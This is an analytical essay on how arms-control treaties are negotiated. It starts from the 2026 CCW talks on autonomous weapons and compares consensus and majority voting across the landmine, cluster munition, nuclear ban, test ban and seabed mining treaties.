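The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" and Human Rights Watch called the results "disappointing". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said states had agreed to go on talking "for the 14th year".

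The new mandate goes a little further than the old one. The experts had been writing elements of an instrument since 2023, and they are now supposed to write a full instrument. If the American or Russian position softened by 2028, a draft would be ready.

But the critics have the stronger argument, because the change leaves the veto in place. Any party can still block the experts' draft, their recommendation on its legal form and the later decision to adopt a protocol. The two countries that removed human verification of targets from a non-binding report in September will presumably object to it in a text that might become law. The conference also missed the 2026 deadline that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set for launching negotiations on an agreement.

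### Why the United States and Russia refused

The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia argued that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. Russia also cited one of its earlier papers, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. Supporters of a treaty replied that existing law was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

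The Russian argument has some merit. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already illegal to use in a populated area, whether a person or a machine fires it. But existing law is unclear about how much control a human must keep over an attack. If the two governments thought the law was clear on this, they had little reason to delete a sentence requiring a human to check the target.

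Russia and the United States also have large military AI programmes, and a binding rule would restrict them more than most countries. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's account, diplomats accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. Løvold blames both countries, because the result gives each of them a veto over any later move to binding rules in the CCW. The two accounts are compatible, because the United States could have looked for a compromise while making sure it was a weak one.

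According to the same summary, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, while China and Iran were among those that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. Because Russia obstructed the talks openly, several of the reluctant governments probably did not have to say no themselves.

### Whether consensus keeps military powers in the room

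Defenders of consensus usually argue that it keeps the military powers at the talks, and the protocol on blinding lasers is some good evidence for this. The parties to the CCW adopted the protocol before any army relied on such weapons, and all five permanent members of the Security Council later joined it.

But the United States had opposed a ban on blinding lasers until shortly before the 1995 conference, when it changed its own policy. Consensus made it easier for the United States to agree once it was willing, but didn't make it willing. Giving up blinding lasers was also a small sacrifice. Armed forces already use weapons with some autonomy and are developing more, as Brazil's delegate reminded the Geneva conference, so giving those up would be a much larger one.

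The evidence is mixed on whether the United States and Russia would leave the talks if they lost the veto. They stay in the First Committee, where they have no veto, and vote against what they dislike. But that committee does not write treaties, and the nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the 2017 talks on banning nuclear weapons. Both countries could refuse to join a CCW protocol, so the veto protects them more from a new standard by which others might judge their weapons than from legal duties.

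Including the United States and Russia also has drawbacks. Their presence weakened the September report, and the November conference lost part of its week because Russia was there. These drawbacks would be worth accepting if the two countries were gradually moving towards a treaty, but since 2023 the United States has moved away from one.

### Disputed voting rules in the climate and plastics talks

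The CCW's parties know that they decide by consensus, whereas the parties in two environmental forums have never agreed on a voting rule.

The UN climate convention required its parties to adopt rules of procedure at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. Rule 42 of the draft, on voting, had several options, including a two-thirds majority on matters of substance once efforts at consensus had failed. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting. Adopting the rules itself took consensus, so the parties could not settle the dispute by a vote. At every conference since, they have applied the draft rules except for rule 42, so consensus is the default.

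Much then depends on the chair, who can overrule a lone objector but risks retaliation at the next meeting. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference declared a package of decisions adopted over Bolivia's explicit objection, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. Two years later in Doha, the president brought down the gavel while Russia was trying to object. Russia retaliated in Bonn in June 2013. With support from Belarus and Ukraine, it held up the agenda of one of the convention's permanent bodies for the entire two-week session because it wanted a discussion of how the parties take decisions.

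Governments began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022. Their draft rules allow a two-thirds vote on substance if consensus fails. The negotiators have applied these rules provisionally but never adopted them. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and others objected to the voting rule, and the dispute took up about two of the five days. It ended with a statement that members disagreed about the rule and would recall their disagreement if anyone tried to use it.

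Nobody has called a vote on the treaty. More than a hundred countries backed limits on plastic production at the session in Busan in December 2024, but oil producers opposed them, and neither that session nor the next, in Geneva in August 2025, produced a treaty. A written but contested majority rule has so far worked much like consensus. Supporters of a treaty on any technology would be better off settling the voting rule before the talks begin, in the decision that authorises them, because states likely to lose a vote will otherwise contest the rule as soon as the talks open.

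### Negotiating outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Just before the November conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" on that model. After it, Løvold wrote that states serious about the problem would now have to pursue rules elsewhere. These calls come from campaigners and humanitarian organisations, and the published accounts of the conference include no offer from a government to host such talks.

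States have already laid the groundwork for treaty talks outside the CCW. Austria held a large international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, and the talks in New York in 2025 included states that do not belong to the CCW. The 163 votes in the First Committee would be far more than the General Assembly needs to convene its own treaty talks, but those votes were for negotiations inside the CCW. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom might well refuse to support talks that the United States had said it would boycott.

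The new mandate makes it harder, for now, to take the talks outside the CCW, because any government that opposes the move can say that experts are already working on an instrument and that everyone should wait until 2028 to see it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear weapons bans, said that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. At that pace, a group of governments that began in early 2027 could have a text before the CCW's experts finish, though the two countries that did most to weaken the mandate would probably not sign it.

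## Treaties adopted by majority vote over great-power objections

Supporters of a treaty blocked in a consensus forum can get it adopted elsewhere in two ways. Willing states can hold their own conference and write its voting rules. Alternatively, the General Assembly can vote to convene a conference or adopt a finished text. Between 1997 and 2017, states used these routes for five major treaties that some of the most powerful countries opposed or declined to support.

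| Treaty | Forum and voting rule | Adoption | Ratifications needed, and date of effect | Main powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine convention | Conference in Oslo; two thirds if consensus failed | 18 September 1997, without a vote | 40; 1 March 1999 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | Conference in Rome, convened by the Assembly; two thirds if consensus failed | 17 July 1998, by 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions | 60; 1 July 2002 | United States, Russia, China, India |
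| Cluster munition convention | Conference in Dublin; two thirds if consensus failed | 30 May 2008, without a vote | 30; 1 August 2010 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms Trade Treaty | UN conference by consensus, then a vote in the Assembly | 2 April 2013, by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | 50; 24 December 2014 | United States, Russia, India |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Conference in New York, convened by the Assembly; two thirds | 7 July 2017, by 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | 50; 22 January 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

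Each treaty needed only a set number of ratifications to enter into force, so no great power could delay it by staying out. France and the United Kingdom joined all of them except the nuclear ban.

### Conferences of willing states

In May 1996, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on mines but did not ban mines altogether. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of 50 states and 24 observers. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy ended the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the draft, and Norway hosted the final negotiations in September 1997.

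The organisers chose the voting rule and also limited full participation to governments that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban, drawn up in Brussels that June. This is probably why the voting rule caused so little trouble, while a similar rule has divided the plastics talks for years. The ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* records that the participants adopted the rules of procedure by consensus. Russia, India and China had no vote. RFE/RL (1997) reported that none of the three attended, although The Irish Times' *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval* described Russia as an observer.

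The United States took full part in Oslo and asked for an exception for the Korean Peninsula. When that failed, it asked for a nine-year delay to some of the duties, the Arms Control Association reported. African states, which made up about a third of the participants, wanted an immediate ban. The Acronym Institute noted that by voting together they could keep any concession to the United States from winning the required two thirds. The rule therefore let any bloc with more than a third of the votes block a proposal, although no single state could.

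The United States withdrew from the talks. President Bill Clinton said the ban would expose American forces to unacceptable risks, and Axworthy said the treaty's supporters "were not prepared to pay any price" to keep the Americans in. The conference then adopted the text without needing to vote, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December.

Governments used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. After the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a ban in November 2006, Norway invited interested states to negotiate one. The talks ended in Dublin in May 2008 with 107 states taking full part. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel were not among them, but many American allies were. The allies obtained Article 21, which lets parties take part in military operations alongside countries that still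 use cluster munitions. A power that stays away can therefore still influence the text through allies that do not want to choose between it and the treaty.

### Treaties made through the General Assembly

The General Assembly cannot limit a conference it convenes to states that share its aim. Every UN member may attend, including those that want the conference to fail.

The UN General Assembly convened the Rome conference of 1998 to create the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States did not want the court to be able to try American soldiers without American consent. But under Article 12 of the statute, the court can try anyone accused of committing such a crime on a member's territory, whatever their nationality. On the last night, the United States proposed an amendment to exempt the official acts of non-members.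 Norway's motion to take no action on it passed by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. The conference did not record how each country voted on the whole statute, but the United States, China and Israel said they had voted against it.

Of the five treaties, the Rome Statute puts the most legal pressure on non-parties. It places no duty on them, but it exposes their leaders and soldiers to prosecution for crimes they commit in member states. In March 2023, the court issued an arrest warrant for Russian president Vladimir Putin. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that summer, but Mongolia, another member, did not arrest him when he visited the next year. The United States, also a non-party, imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges and prosecutors in 2025. The statute has therefore constrained powerful non-parties somewhat, but they can put pressure on the court in return.

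The Arms Trade Treaty regulates exports of conventional weapons. In 2009, the United States agreed to support talks only if they worked by consensus, and the UN General Assembly accepted this condition. The first conference ended without a treaty in July 2012 after American diplomats asked for more time. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a second conference on 28 March 2013. Five days later, the Assembly adopted the text by majority vote. The United States voted in favour, while Russia, China and India abstained.

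This quickly got around three objectors, but none of them was a great power. The supporters also adopted the draft with all the concessions they had made in the hope of consensus. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 it told the UN that it did not intend to. China abstained from the vote but joined the treaty in 2020.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the clearest case of a majority acting over the objections of the powers most affected. In December 2016, the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene the negotiations. Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council voted against, and China abstained. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the talks, and it cast the only vote against the text. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces the treaty to the Humanitarian Initiative,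 a group of states without nuclear weapons that wanted to shift the debate towards the human effects of nuclear war.

The absence of the nuclear-armed states affected the treaty's text. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, the treaty leaves for later the decision on which "competent international authority" would verify that a state had dismantled its weapons. The negotiators could hardly have settled this without the nuclear-armed states, which know most about dismantling warheads and would have to let the inspectors in.

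### What happened to landmines

The landmine convention has the longest record and the best data of the three weapons bans. Most of the data come from Landmine Monitor, which provides research for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and so has an interest in the treaty's success. But it publishes figures that embarrass the treaty's members.

The treaty's effect is clearest in stockpiles. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that 94 parties have finished destroying their anti-personnel mines, more than 55 million in all. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still have some mines. States outside the treaty probably hold almost as many mines as its members have destroyed, and Russia alone may have about 26 million.

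More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. The 2025 list of those that still make them or have not ruled it out includes twelve countries, none of them a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing the mines. Clearance has been slower. According to Global Rift, the number of countries and territories with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

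Casualties recorded by Landmine Monitor fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, then rose to 19 a day in 2025. The 2025 total of 6,929 was the highest in five years, and about 84 per cent of the victims were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The figure of 26,000 a year that news reports often gave in 1997 was a rough estimate and is not comparable with the later counts of individual cases.

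These numbers are a weaker measure of the treaty's effect than they seem, because they include victims of other explosives left behind by war, and mines can kill people long after the fighting ends. Syria had 1,602 casualties in 2025, over 50 per cent more than in 2024, mainly because civilians were returning to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 and factory-made anti-personnel mines 1,540. The treaty bans improvised mines that a victim sets off, but armed groups, which lay many of them, cannot join it. However, the tripling of casualties from factory-made mines between 2020 and 2024 is harder to discount.

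Most of the states that have used mines recently are not parties to the treaty. Landmine Monitor found extensive use by Russia in Ukraine and by government forces in Myanmar, and reports of use by Iran and North Korea along their borders. But it also found growing signs of use by Ukraine, which is a party. There is good evidence that the treaty led its members to destroy their mine stockpiles, and fairly good evidence that it reduced production. The evidence that it changed how non-parties fight is much weaker.

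### Whether stigma restrains states outside a treaty

Campaigners argue that a ban influences even the states that matter most, which these treaties are criticized for leaving out. They say the ban stigmatizes the weapon, so other governments and the public come to see its use as shameful. Parties stop buying the weapon, which shrinks its market, and their banks and pension funds may stop investing in its makers. Allies of a non-party may refuse to let it store or move the weapon on their territory, and opponents at home can quote the treaty against the government. Each use then causes the government more trouble than before, even though the treaty does not bind it.

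Older cases support this view. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, a history of the negotiations published by the Red Cross, notes that two major powers voted against the 1899 prohibition of dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, and that several states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against gas. The United States ratified the protocol only in 1975. The vast majority of states have nevertheless observed both bans.

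American companies and policy also provide some evidence. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 and again in 2022 it adopted policies against using them outside Korea.

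Global Rift goes further and says that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines. This overstates their restraint, since India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border in 2001 and 2002, and Russia used mines in Chechnya. The American ban on exporting mines dates from 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though the campaign against mines may have influenced both.

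Sceptics reply that states give up only weapons they do not need. On this view, the countries that join a ban are mostly those that lose little by it, and non-parties refrain from using the weapon only until they are in a serious war. The treaties make giving up a weapon easier by leaving substitutes legal. Delval and Rogers (2026) point out in *Legality and Reality* that the landmine convention, for example, does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

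American policy since 2017 fits the sceptics' view quite well. In 2008, the United States promised to stop using all but its most reliable cluster munitions by the end of 2018, but it dropped the promise in 2017. From July 2023, it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was running short of artillery shells. In November and December 2024, it announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The governments that have used mines most in recent years also have little to fear from the press, voters or courts at home. Stigma probably works best on democracies, and a democracy with an authoritarian rival might see that as a reason not to accept a ban.

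### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

If the sceptics are right, members as well as non-parties should return to a banned weapon when they start to need it. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested this prediction on Russia's neighbours.

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munition convention. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined it. All five countries have now left the landmine convention. According to MAG, a charity that clears mines, the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. No humanitarian disarmament treaty has lost more members, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

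The five governments gave Russia as the reason. Poland's notice, as recorded in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), condemns the "aggressive and destabilizing actions" of Russia and Belarus. The five governments are also planning to rearm. Lithuania intended to start producing mines with Finland in 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2025), and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland plan to make millions of mines.

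Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under Article 20 of the landmine convention, withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine instead told the UN in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. It argues that it can suspend certain obligations during an international armed conflict, but Landmine Monitor disputes this, as UN News (2025) reported. The withdrawal clause is supposed to keep states in the treaty during a war, when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a government that fears a war a reason to leave before one begins.

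The withdrawals only partly support the sceptics. Finland shares about 1,340 kilometres of border with Russia and stayed out of the treaty until 2012 because its army relied on mines. It then destroyed more than a million of them, giving up a weapon it considered useful. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that Finland aims to sign contracts for replacements by the end of 2027 and expects full delivery in the 2030s. A treaty that makes its members destroy their stocks and close their factories can therefore delay their rearmament even after they leave.

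So far, only Russia's neighbours have withdrawn from the landmine convention. Landmine Monitor recorded that the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025. Lebanon has joined since then, and the convention now binds 162 countries, according to ABC News. Lebanon gave up mines despite having fought Israel repeatedly, although it also has much mined land and benefits from foreign help in clearing it.

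Belarus is another exception. It had destroyed all its 3.4 million mines by April 2017 and has never signalled that it might leave the treaty, according to Ivanova (2026). But it is allied with Russia, which has plenty of mines and no duty to give them up, so staying in is probably less of a military disadvantage for Belarus than it would be for Finland.

### Nuclear arsenals since 2017

By November 2026, 101 states had signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), but none of them had nuclear weapons. The 101 are just over half of the 197 states counted in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

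The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the world had about 15,000 nuclear warheads at the start of 2017 and about 12,200 at the start of 2025. The total fell because the United States and Russia were dismantling warheads that they had already retired. The number available for military use stayed at around 9,500. China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads to about 600, and in 2021 the United Kingdom raised the limit on its own arsenal. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

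The ban may still have had an effect, since arsenals might have grown faster without it, but it is hard to find a decision by a nuclear-armed state that the treaty changed. The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and issued a declaration expressing alarm at the growing reliance on nuclear deterrence and the modernisation of arsenals, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

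The treaty is more effective on matters that require only its own members to act. At the same conference, the parties agreed by consensus to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

Defenders of the treaty can fairly say that nine years is a short time, since the United States took fifty to ratify the gas protocol. But the comparison with landmines is not encouraging, because armies treat mines as one useful weapon among many, whereas nuclear-armed governments consider their arsenals essential to their survival. If the sceptics are even partly right about stigma, it should have the least effect on weapons like these.

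### The seabed mining rules of 1982

The weapons bans mostly require states to refrain from something, so their members can comply whether or not other states do. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea went further by setting up an international system to run a new industry, deep-seabed mining. Most of the countries that voted for it did not have the technology, so it is the closest test so far of whether a majority can make rules for a technology that others hold.

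Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. During the 1970s, groups of companies from the United States, Western Europe, Canada and Japan spent heavily on ways to collect them. Developing countries feared that these companies would take all the profits. The UN General Assembly had declared the seabed beyond national borders "the common heritage of mankind" in 1970, and in 1973 a UN conference began negotiating a treaty on seabed mining and almost every other use of the sea.

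The conference tried hard to avoid voting. Under a gentlemen's agreement, delegates would not vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. If they did vote, a decision needed two thirds of those voting, and that majority had to include at least half of all the states taking part in the session. By 1980, they had a nearly complete draft. Its part on mining, Part XI, had several features that mattered to the companies and their governments:

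- A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value. An International Seabed Authority would let it mine one and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company owned by the Authority.
- The company had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market.
- The Authority would limit production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.
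- Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the system. If it could not reach agreement within five years, three quarters of the parties could adopt amendments and, by ratifying them, bind all the others.

President Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and asked for changes to all of these except the reserved sites. The other delegations made some concessions, including special rights for companies and states that had already invested in exploration, but not enough to satisfy him. The United States requested a vote, and on 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against. The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and West Germany were among those abstaining, and France and Japan voted in favour.

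The United States had already passed a law in 1980 allowing its companies to mine the seabed under national licences. Several allies passed similar laws, and in 1984 eight countries, including France and Japan, agreed not to license overlapping sites. A second system for seabed mining therefore existed ten years before the convention took effect.

The convention received its 60th ratification, the last it needed, in November 1993 and was due to enter into force a year later. Almost all of the 60 states were developing countries, and they would have had to pay for the Authority and the Enterprise without help from any large industrial economy. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks on the mining rules since 1990, and the approaching date made the talks urgent. On 28 July 1994, the General Assembly voted 121 to 0, with 7 abstentions, to adopt an agreement on how to implement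 Part XI.

The agreement in effect rewrote the earlier terms. It cancelled the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the review conference's power to bind dissenting states. States no longer had to finance the Enterprise, which would begin operating through joint ventures. It also guaranteed a seat on the Authority's Council to the world's largest economy, which meant the United States, if it joined.

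The new voting rules gave the industrial countries a collective veto. The Council still takes most substantive decisions by a two-thirds majority, but a majority in any of its chambers can now block them. One chamber consists of four of the largest consumers of the metals and another of four of the largest investors in seabed mining, so three states in either chamber can block a decision.

These concessions won over nearly all the countries that had stayed out. Germany joined in 1994, China, France and Japan in 1996, and Russia and the United Kingdom in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on the convention.

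The majority won the vote but later lost much of what it had voted for, largely because it needed the industrial countries' money and technology to make the rules work. It did keep the Authority, the reserved sites and the principle of common heritage, which it might not have obtained in 1994 if it had started from nothing. The convention was also about to take effect with or without the industrial countries, which gave them a reason to negotiate.

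Two other changes made the compromise easier. The end of the Cold War had weakened support for state-run industries like the Enterprise, and metal prices had fallen so far that nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially. The two sides could therefore disagree for twelve years without much harm. If mining had been profitable in 1985, companies would probably have started under national licences, and the majority would have had much less to bargain with.

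The dispute with the United States continued after the other industrial countries returned. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law, and within a week a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine part of the Pacific seabed. The head of the Authority replied that no state could mine there outside the system set up by the convention, which the United States has never joined.

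## Entry-into-force conditions and ratification in stages

The treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons each needed only a set number of ratifications to take effect, so no great power could hold them up. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. India lost its veto over the text in 1996, when the General Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote, but India is one of the 44 and can still keep it from taking effect. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 are not among the 179 states that have ratified it.

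### How the test ban got past India

In late 1993, the General Assembly asked the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, to negotiate a test ban. By the summer of 1996, the Dutch chair, Jaap Ramaker, had a final draft. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a short history from a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, describes what delegates still disputed. The draft allowed computer simulations and experiments that caused no nuclear explosion, so the nuclear powers could go on improving their weapons. It contained no direct commitment to disarm, and it could not take effect until every state on a long list had ratified it.

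India had all of these complaints and blocked consensus in August. Australia then put the treaty to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996). Bhutan and Libya voted with India. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty used the same route in 2013, but their treaty could enter into force once any fifty states had ratified it. The test ban went to the Assembly with its list of required ratifications unchanged, so it still needed India's.

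### Why the treaty lists 44 states

ACRONYM Reports' *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a detailed history of the talks, explains where the list came from. Eight states were thought able to test a nuclear weapon: the five declared nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Russia, China, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Egypt wanted all eight to join before the treaty bound anyone. This was reasonable. Pakistan, for example, did not want to give up testing while India remained free to test.

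India, China and Israel objected to a rule that singled them out, so instead of naming the eight openly, the negotiators looked for a longer list that included them all. They first tried listing the countries that would host the main monitoring stations, but India responded by withdrawing its stations. The final list, from which India could not withdraw, consists of the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to tables published by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

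The disguise gave a veto to 36 other states, including Peru and Bangladesh. Three of the 36 (Egypt, Iran and North Korea) are among the nine now missing. But a shorter list would not have saved the treaty, because six of the original eight are missing too. Most of the other rules that delegates discussed are easy to test against the ratifications of 2026:

| Rule for entry into force | Would the treaty be in force now? |
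|---|---|
| Any 65 states, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes |
| Any 40 states plus the five declared nuclear powers, a design the United States favoured | No; China, Russia and the United States are missing |
| The eight states able to test, a British idea | No; only France and the United Kingdom have ratified |
| Any 65 of the 68 states with reactors, an Iranian idea | No; at least nine are missing |
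| A list that the ratifying states could vote to waive after two years, an Australian idea | Probably, for the states that chose to go ahead |
| A list for five years, then 75 ratifications, Ramaker's compromise | Yes, unless the ratifying states voted against it |
| All 44 listed states, the rule adopted | No; nine are missing |

Jaap Ramaker's compromise for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty deserved more attention than it got. For the first five years, the treaty could have entered into force only if every state on a list ratified it. If some had not done so by then, but at least 75 states had ratified, it would have taken effect automatically 180 days later unless one of the ratifying states asked for a conference. The conference could then have brought the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority, and a state that disagreed could have deferred its own membership until every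 listed state had ratified. More than 80 states had ratified by the end of 2001, so the treaty could have been in force in 2002.

Russia and the United Kingdom rejected Ramaker's proposal out of hand, although the right to defer would have met much of their concern. Russia ratified in 2000, and the United States never did. Under Ramaker's rule, Russia could have asked for a conference and deferred its own membership until every listed state had ratified. The 44-state rule also protects states that ratify early from being bound before their rivals, but it has kept the treaty from binding any state.

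The treaty provides for regular conferences on how to speed up ratification, but they can decide only by consensus and cannot waive the list of states that must ratify. Some delegates were already calling this a "handwringing conference" in 1996. The fourteenth conference met in New York in September 2025 and called for further action.

### The veto of a national legislature

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature. Under the US Constitution, ratification also needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can block any treaty. Republican opponents argued that a test ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected. Sixty-two senators asked to postpone the vote, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few opponents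 refused. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, as Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325* (1999) records. It was the first security treaty the Senate had rejected since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

No president has brought the treaty back to a vote. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he never had the votes and spent his effort on a different arms treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In 2025, the United States cast the only vote against the First Committee's annual resolution on the treaty, explaining that it was "not currently pursuing" ratification.

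Domestic ratification can be a real obstacle or an excuse, and other governments sometimes find it hard to tell which. President Clinton wanted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but could not get it through the US Senate. China's national legislature has had the treaty since around 2000, but it does not defy the government, so the delay is the government's choice.

One country's failure to ratify can also affect others. Reuters' *Putin revokes Russia's ratification of nuclear test ban treaty* (2023) reported that President Vladimir Putin signed a law on 2 November 2023 revoking Russia's ratification, which he said would bring Russia into line with the United States. Russia remains a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does. The treaty's exit clause requires six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision, but the clause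 was not in force, so Russia didn't have to follow it. The revocation raised the number of required ratifications still missing from eight to nine. States can therefore revoke their ratifications while a treaty waits to enter into force, and a longer wait gives them more chances to do so.

Of the nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification now in effect. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. In the summer of 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

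### What the test ban does without being in force

Two months after the General Assembly adopted the treaty, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build its verification system, and the commission has in practice run much of that system since. The full design has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, spread across 89 countries. The stations listen for seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. By August 2026, 309 of the 337 facilities were certified, according to NAN's *CTBTO calls for global commitment to end nuclear-ban testing*. States that have not ratified the treaty also take part, including China, where the commission certified another station in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

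The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. For smaller explosions, the treaty relies on inspectors, but its preparatory commission cannot send them until the treaty is in force.

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its old test site, in a large underground chamber that muffled the shock. An American official cited a magnitude 2.75 seismic signal recorded at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, a station in the treaty's monitoring network. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. According to *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova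 and Alvira, 2026), he later added that it had picked up two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, too weak to identify their cause with confidence. China denied the charge. An inspection might have settled the matter, but neither country has ratified the treaty that would allow one.

Countries have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than twelve in the past thirty years. The treaty deserves some of the credit, because it gave governments a common standard and a good chance of catching a violator. But the five declared nuclear powers had all stopped testing before it opened for signature, and India and Pakistan stopped after their 1998 tests without signing it. In October 2025, President Donald Trump ordered testing to resume. His energy secretary denied that explosions were planned, and none had taken place by September 2026. Restraint has so far lasted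 without a binding ban. However, Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that many delegations at the 2025 conference stressed that voluntary moratoria could not replace one.

### Named powers and shares of an activity

Naming states in an entry-into-force clause can work when those states want the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and forty other states, and took effect in March 1970. The three named powers had sponsored the treaty and wanted it in force, so giving them a veto did no harm. France and China also had nuclear weapons, but the clause did not name them, and neither joined until 1992. Requiring their ratification too would have delayed the treaty by 22 years.

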